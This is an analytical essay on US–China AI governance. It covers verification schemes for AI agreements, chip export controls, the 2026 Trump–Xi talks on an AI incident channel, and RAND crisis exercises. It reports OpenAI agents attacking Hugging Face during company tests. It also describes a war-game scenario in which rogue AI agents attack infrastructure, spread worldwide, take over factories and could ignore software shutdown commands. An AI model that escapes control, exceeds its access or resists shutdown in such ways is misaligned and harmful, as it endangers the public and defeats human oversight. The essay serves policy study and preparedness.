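In the collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" where nuclear arms control, the obvious model for a larger agreement, fails. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that are a small part of the economy, so inspectors can count missile silos without learning much about anything else. AI is used throughout the economy, and its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. A model that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan them for an army. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the two apart would learn military and commercial secrets, which neither government would allow.

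Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of trying to control all AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems and help cover the cost of compliance, and because those that stayed out could lose valuable markets. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who expects competitors to cut corners and cause catastrophic accidents, also calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives.

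Advanced chips would be an obvious reward for joining. A Chinese company could buy them as long as it met the standards. But American controls mostly restrict Chinese buyers because they are Chinese, so a careful company in Shanghai has little advantage over a reckless one. Using chips as a reward would mean relaxing the controls for some Chinese developers.

The cartel is also aimed more at war than at loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company's own tests, and a label distinguishing them from military systems would not have stopped them. The cartel would address loss of control only if its safety protocols also applied to civilian laboratories.

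### What inspectors would check

Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI development would need to find the chips, learn what they were being used for and assess the resulting models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) explains these tasks in plain language, drawing on a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

Finding the chips is the task most like ordinary arms control. Each government could declare its data centres and the chips inside, and inspectors could check these declarations against manufacturers' sales records and visit the sites.

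Learning what the chips are doing is harder, because no company will let a rival state read its code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme in which data centres would install hardware built only for verification. The governments would also create a separate data centre, verified by both, to run computations without revealing the underlying information. In one possible version, the hardware would store sealed records of the work in short segments. The shared centre would choose some at random, run them again, and report only whether the results matched what the operator had declared.

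Light sampling could catch a large training run. Suppose the shared centre repeats one segment in a thousand, and a forbidden run fills 5,000 segments. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. A forbidden run of only 100 segments would go undetected about nine times in ten. The method therefore suits limits on the largest models much better than limits on small ones.

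It also works only on chips that the inspectors know about. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million Nvidia H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required a report, would take roughly 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. In principle, 1.3 million H100s could support 40 such runs at once, although each would need a large site with a conspicuous supply of electricity.

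In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Heim and two co-authors outside RAND studied how to verify agreements on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips. Their example is a rule that developers may deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security and found them manageable. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time.

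Baker and colleagues do not think the system is ready, since many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. They also warn that it would need guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. The methods that rely on people need less new hardware, but an engineer who told a foreign government about a secret national project would risk prosecution for espionage.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, finding that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to the paper, verification is likely to be much harder for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where inspection faces severe political obstacles. Washington and Beijing might therefore be able to verify a limit on training long before a ban on autonomous drones.

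### What the checks would give away

Cooperation on safety can also leak technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures how well an AI system helps with cyber attacks. A developer could use the same test to train a system to attack better. Research into how models work internally, done largely to show that a model is safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that need less computing power. These designs are no safer, but they help developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies subject to export controls.

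Chip controls therefore make it riskier for the United States to share safety research. A technique that halves the computing a model needs is worth more to a developer who cannot buy chips than to one who can, so an American official who wants the controls to work has a reason to keep it secret. According to the RAND commentary, nontechnical topics carry less risk.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether cooperation in each area of technical research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that work on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. That is encouraging, since a larger agreement lacks both. Chinese and American engineers could design an inspection device together without teaching each other much about building a better model,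 and each side would have more reason to trust a device it helped design.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. According to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, the US Treasury signalled before the first meeting, in Beijing, that the two would discuss AI, particularly "security and threats from nonstate actors." Scholars had helped prepare for such talks through an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which Americans and members of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, delegates from both countries examined whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state actors, and whether two governments would be enough.

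Loss of control also came up in unofficial meetings. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that they visited China two weeks before the May summit, presented the danger to Chinese counterparts and found a basis for structured dialogue. The visit took place more than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so interest in the subject predated the summer's incidents.

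After the attack, the subject reached the official agenda. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed how to communicate about agents behaving uncontrollably and cyber attacks by non-state groups (Arab 48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). These risks fall under artificial entities and empowered nonexperts, the two problems on which Chase and Marcellino had found only reasons to cooperate.

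On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The main difference is that the Americans call the technology "Super Intelligence," Trump's preferred name. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

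A week later the November round was still due, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a separate round had appeared by early December. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had already argued that the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

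In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo, the critic of the chip controls, says he thinks a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Washington has dropped its federal reporting rules, and under California's law, companies report incidents to the state government. The channel could therefore depend on what American companies choose to tell the Treasury. This is a small example of Sytsma and Moon's finding that a state needs oversight at home before it can make credible promises abroad.

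Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, in the direction Chase and Marcellino suggested. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a system that then chooses its own targets.

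### Whether the incidents produced a shared view of the danger

Both governments now say that AI can escape human control. According to China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control." Bessent put uncontrolled agents on the American list of risks, but in May his department had emphasised non-state actors. The timing suggests, but cannot prove, that the incidents widened the American agenda.

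The United States and China have not agreed on how large the danger is or what it justifies. On 8 September, after the Hugging Face attack had become public, Bessent rejected a pause. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it. The Chinese foreign ministry supports the bilateral dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

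The Center for American Progress wants the dialogue to define the kind of security threat that would oblige both countries to slow frontier development. That would test whether they share a view of the danger far better than a hotline does. A government can want a hotline for when a foreign agent breaks into a hospital's computers without believing that the next AI model could endanger everyone. Abraham and colleagues' model of mutual restraint requires both governments to believe that it could. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

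### Chip controls as leverage

People who hope the controls will help produce an agreement argue that China wants chips badly enough to accept inspections or limits on training in exchange for them. Washington could offer chips in stages, with each delivery depending on compliance. The controls also make computing power easier to count, since licences leave records.

In September, however, the United States kept chip controls out of the AI talks, as Stanciuc reported. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts instead of trading concessions, with any dialogue on export controls held separately. There is a good case for this separation, because the experts could keep meeting when the two governments quarrel over chips. But it also means Washington cannot use chips as leverage in the safety talks.

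The chips have instead been bargaining material in the wider relationship. Bessent has led on both trade and AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September discussions on AI as part of the economic and trade consultations. Before Shenzhen, Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), and he told reporters that nobody should "insult China just before you get there." He also suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the summits. If Washington relaxes a limit to keep a summit friendly, it can't offer the same relaxation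 later in return for access to a data centre.

The chips on offer may not provide much leverage. The H200 is the best chip Chinese customers can buy under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few while China builds up its own industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed products of that generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

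Rented computing gives Washington more to bargain with. A rule announced on 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese developers from using American chips in overseas data centres. These developers already rent a lot of computing abroad, so access to it would be a valuable offer. Their use of it would also be easy to inspect because the chips would be in a third country, and the data centre's owner could cut off a customer who broke the rules.

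China can also apply pressure. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted. If both sides treat the controls as part of a wider dispute over minerals, tariffs and farm goods, the United States will have to weigh AI safety against those issues when it seeks concessions in return for chips.

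Congress may limit the president's power to decide on chip controls. According to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, legislators planned in December to add measures to the annual defence bill that would strengthen their oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips and close the cloud loophole. Closer oversight would make it harder to give up the controls, whether for a trade deal or a safety agreement.

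### Chip controls as provocation

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attack on their country's development. On 17 November the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, Global Times reported. He said they violated common understandings between the two countries. If Beijing sees new chip rules as breaking an earlier bargain, it will question whether Washington would keep an agreement on AI.

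American reassurances don't help much. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He added that it would insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Someone in Beijing who already believes the United States is trying to contain China could accept both statements and still see the chip controls as a way to keep China weaker.

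But the controls have not stopped the talks. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of that meeting still promised greater cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump to prevent further controls. Guo complained about trade and Chinese companies, which is weaker evidence of the belief that worries Frelinger and Mueller, that the United States means to reach AGI first and shut China out for good. The strongest claim against the controls, that they make any cooperation impossible, therefore looks wrong. But so far China has agreed only to talk, report incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions, none of which requires it to accept inspectors or give up a model.

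The controls may do more harm to an agreement that depends on inspection. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would expose its suppliers, so Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count, and the amnesty would reward the smugglers. Chips made in China are a longer-term problem because Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records would not include them, and American regulators could not require location checks or licences inside them. Bessent believes that China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, foreign-designed chips will supply much of China's computing for some time. During that limited period, selling tracked chips could give inspectors a better count than refusing to sell any.

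To use that period, the United States would have to offer chips that Chinese companies want, on conditions that they and their government could accept, and say in advance what China could do to get more. People who value the controls as leverage for safety should want to state those terms early, before Chinese factories make the offer less attractive. Those who mainly want to preserve the American lead have much less reason to state any terms, because they want China to stay short of chips even if it behaves well.

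## How participants in RAND's crisis exercises weighed the two concerns

Officials can hold both concerns for years without ranking them if nothing forces a decision, but RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises require one. Participants act as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. In one crisis the threat is China's drive for AGI, and in another it is AI systems that attack people.

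### How an exercise works

Ten to 16 participants play the principals, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one. They discuss what the government should aim for, consider options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and settle on advice for the president. In a second turn the crisis worsens or changes direction, and afterwards the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first response. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

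RAND adapted the format from its older "Day After" exercises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain the choice by saying that AGI's effects could be so large and so hard to foresee that Washington will probably make policy more in response to crises than in advance. The exercises are meant to find out what officials would need to know in a crisis, what capabilities they would want and which plans they would wish they already had.

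An exercise that starts after the damage has begun leaves less room for warnings of catastrophe than for concerns about US–China competition. People who fear catastrophe mostly want governments to act early, by testing models or slowing their development. Players have little reason to discuss either measure unless the facilitator asks them to work backwards.

Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions in about a year, which used nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That comes to about 13 players a session. RAND has since run many more, but the two reports compared here cover ten sessions in total.

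A notetaker records each discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it use the notes to identify the judgements that the players' decisions depended on. The analysts also include capabilities that the discussion only implied. Smith and colleagues report how many sessions an idea came up in, but never how many players supported it.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise about the US–China race to AGI. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

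Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They could not check the technical progress that the Chinese timetable assumed, and the company had an obvious interest in being believed. A government that accepted a false claim might start racing a rival that was far from AGI, the kind of mistake Mitre warned about when discussing instability.

Players spent much of the discussion on speed. They debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw a chance to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data, which might help them move faster but would also give foreign spies more to steal.

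Two disagreements shaped what players recommended. The first was about first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit a state might gain by reaching AGI before its rival. Players who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they took options that would help American developers but make relations with China less stable.

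The other disagreement was about safety. Players who thought falling behind China was a greater threat than AI's danger to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed the danger were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an entente with China. They used "entente" to mean an understanding with Beijing, not the strategy of democratic superiority that Tegmark calls by the same name.

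Players facing a rival discussed safety, and those who cared most about it gave different advice from the others. The key takeaways do not include how many players took each side, so they don't show whether either concern prevailed. They also don't show whether players' views of the danger shaped their advice, since a player who already wanted to race might have played down the danger to justify it.

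The two disagreements are separate but easy to confuse. A player would have struggled to choose if they believed both that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world and that nobody could control the system.

The scenario also made an entente somewhat easier to recommend. By the second turn the Americans seemed to be ahead, so players who favoured restraint would have been offering it while in the lead. A version in which a Chinese company crossed the threshold first would be a harder test of their support for restraint.

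Some of the players' requests, as Predd and colleagues report them, favoured neither concern over the other. The players wanted the government to build the capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to set up a framework for working with the companies. A government with these abilities could run a crash programme more competently, but it could also check whether American laboratories were obeying a pause.

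### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, adjusting it slightly along the way. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts much of the country, and similar attacks occur elsewhere in the world.

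All four groups discussed who had done it, and whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended almost entirely on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
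| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

Players saw that these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. They therefore wanted a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. In the meantime they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. But fear of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive preventive action before they knew who was to blame.

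A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate. Every group wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

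Every group also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Players wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that officials on both sides would already know the subject.

Players still worried about China after deciding they needed its help. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency while the United States was preoccupied. In all four sessions, at least some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. They saw the loss of control as a reason to build more AI quickly, and wanted a plan to keep research and development going under attack.

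Participants disagreed most openly about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Two groups considered requiring shutdown switches in networked products and worried about their effects on security and civil rights. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, because an agent that had taken over a robot could ignore a software command. Many robots are also imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to take part.

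Smith and colleagues emphasise three capabilities, which they present as the players' suggestions: fast analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, critical infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems. The analysis might require help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with some of the capabilities in place to see whether they would help.

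### Cooperation before and after a disaster

The players in Robot Insurgency agreed on working with China only after the designers had told them who the attacker was. A real government might wait much longer to find out, or never be certain. If it had spent the first week preparing for war in the Taiwan Strait, it would have to ask for help from a country it had just threatened. Suspicion of a rival could therefore ruin the response to a rogue AI even if everyone agreed in principle that it required cooperation.

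The cooperation also required much less sacrifice than an entente in Two Moonshots would have. Once AI agents are attacking everyone, neither country gains by letting them spread, and the United States can help China stop them without giving up any of its lead. In Two Moonshots, players disagreed about whether to give up an advantage to avoid a disaster that might never happen. The two concerns were easiest to reconcile after the harm had occurred, when restraint could no longer prevent it.

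The US government responded in roughly this way after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bessent rejected a pause but proposed an incident alert system to China. That attack was tiny compared with the one in the exercise, so the government's response does little to validate the exercise.

The two reports agree most closely that the government lacks the ability to understand frontier models and work quickly with the companies that make them. The reporting requirements Matheny proposed in 2023 would have provided part of that ability, and someone with either concern could support them. But some of the agreement comes from how the reports were produced, since Predd and Smith worked on both and the whole series looks for missing capabilities and plans.

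Later exercises led to similar recommendations for the government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring how dangerous capabilities spread, improving biological surveillance and early warning, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. A government trying to keep dangerous biological knowledge from terrorists would need all three, although someone could want the first two out of fear of an epidemic and the third out of fear of China.

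RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploits Americans' grievances about AI's safety and its effect on jobs, starting with an information campaign and moving on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. The recommendations include export controls coordinated with allies and credible safety commitments from AI companies.

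In this scenario, a safety commitment also helps the United States compete, because a company that people trust is harder to use in propaganda. But an official who had played the scenario might be quicker to dismiss a sincere complaint about AI safety as Chinese influence.

### Breakwater and the temptation to strike first

All the Day After players in the two reports advise an American president, so no player decides what China does. A newer RAND game, Breakwater, looks at how the competitors might treat each other. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) examines preventive action, meaning an attack on a rival's AI industry by cyber, military or other means outside normal peacetime competition. A country might attack to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first.

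The designers want to learn when competitors would take such a step, how competitors' beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks they accept, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND describes the results of the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

A government that expected its rival to reach AGI in a year might accept a risk of war that it would refuse if AGI were ten years away. But if it expected AGI within days, it might decide that it was too late to attack. The models of racing and sabotage require assumptions about what each government believes, whereas players in a game form their beliefs from incomplete information, as real officials would.

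Another game, Intelligence Rising, offers some evidence in the meantime. A group of academics has developed it since 2019, and players take the roles of political leaders and company executives. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues set out its lessons in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead from deploying a transformative AI system. Companies usually end up racing one another, and often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

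Both findings support the view that racing is dangerous, but game designers can build some of that danger into the game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's choice shows how readily informed people turn to export controls, but the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement and isn't evidence that chip controls provoke war.

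### How much the exercises can prove

Girven describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness." They can show which beliefs lead people from a fear of AI or of China to a particular recommendation, but not what share of American officials would put one fear ahead of the other or what any government would do.

The players were not a representative group. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. In the fourth, all 11 were current or former officials. RAND first invited people from offices that dealt with AI, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in the subject and others whom participants or RAND's experts recommended. A real crisis meeting might include several people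 who had barely thought about AI and would take much longer to believe that a computer program had attacked Los Angeles on its own.

The points on which all four groups agreed deserve the most confidence, because both experienced officials and junior analysts shared them. These include the early questions about Chinese involvement and the later wish to cooperate with Beijing. But the designers prompted both reactions by withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn and, in the second, describing agents that were attacking the whole world. If the agents had attacked only American systems, some players might have kept suspecting China whatever the intelligence agencies told them.

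A game also weakens players' caution, because nobody will die if they are wrong. Burdette, Mueller and their co-authors expected leaders' ordinary caution, along with nuclear deterrence, to keep AI from directly causing a major war. Players may find it easier to be generous too, since they don't have to defend an entente to Congress.

Comparing the two scenarios can't isolate the effect of the threat, because the players, deadlines and options also differed. RAND could estimate that effect better by randomly assigning players to two versions of Two Moonshots that differed in only one fact, such as whether the new model had already escaped from a test. If each player privately recorded a recommendation before and after the discussion, the results would show how far evidence of danger reduced support for racing, and whether other players' warnings about China restored it. Smith and colleagues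 say they need to run a scenario enough times to identify trends before they can judge which policies are best.
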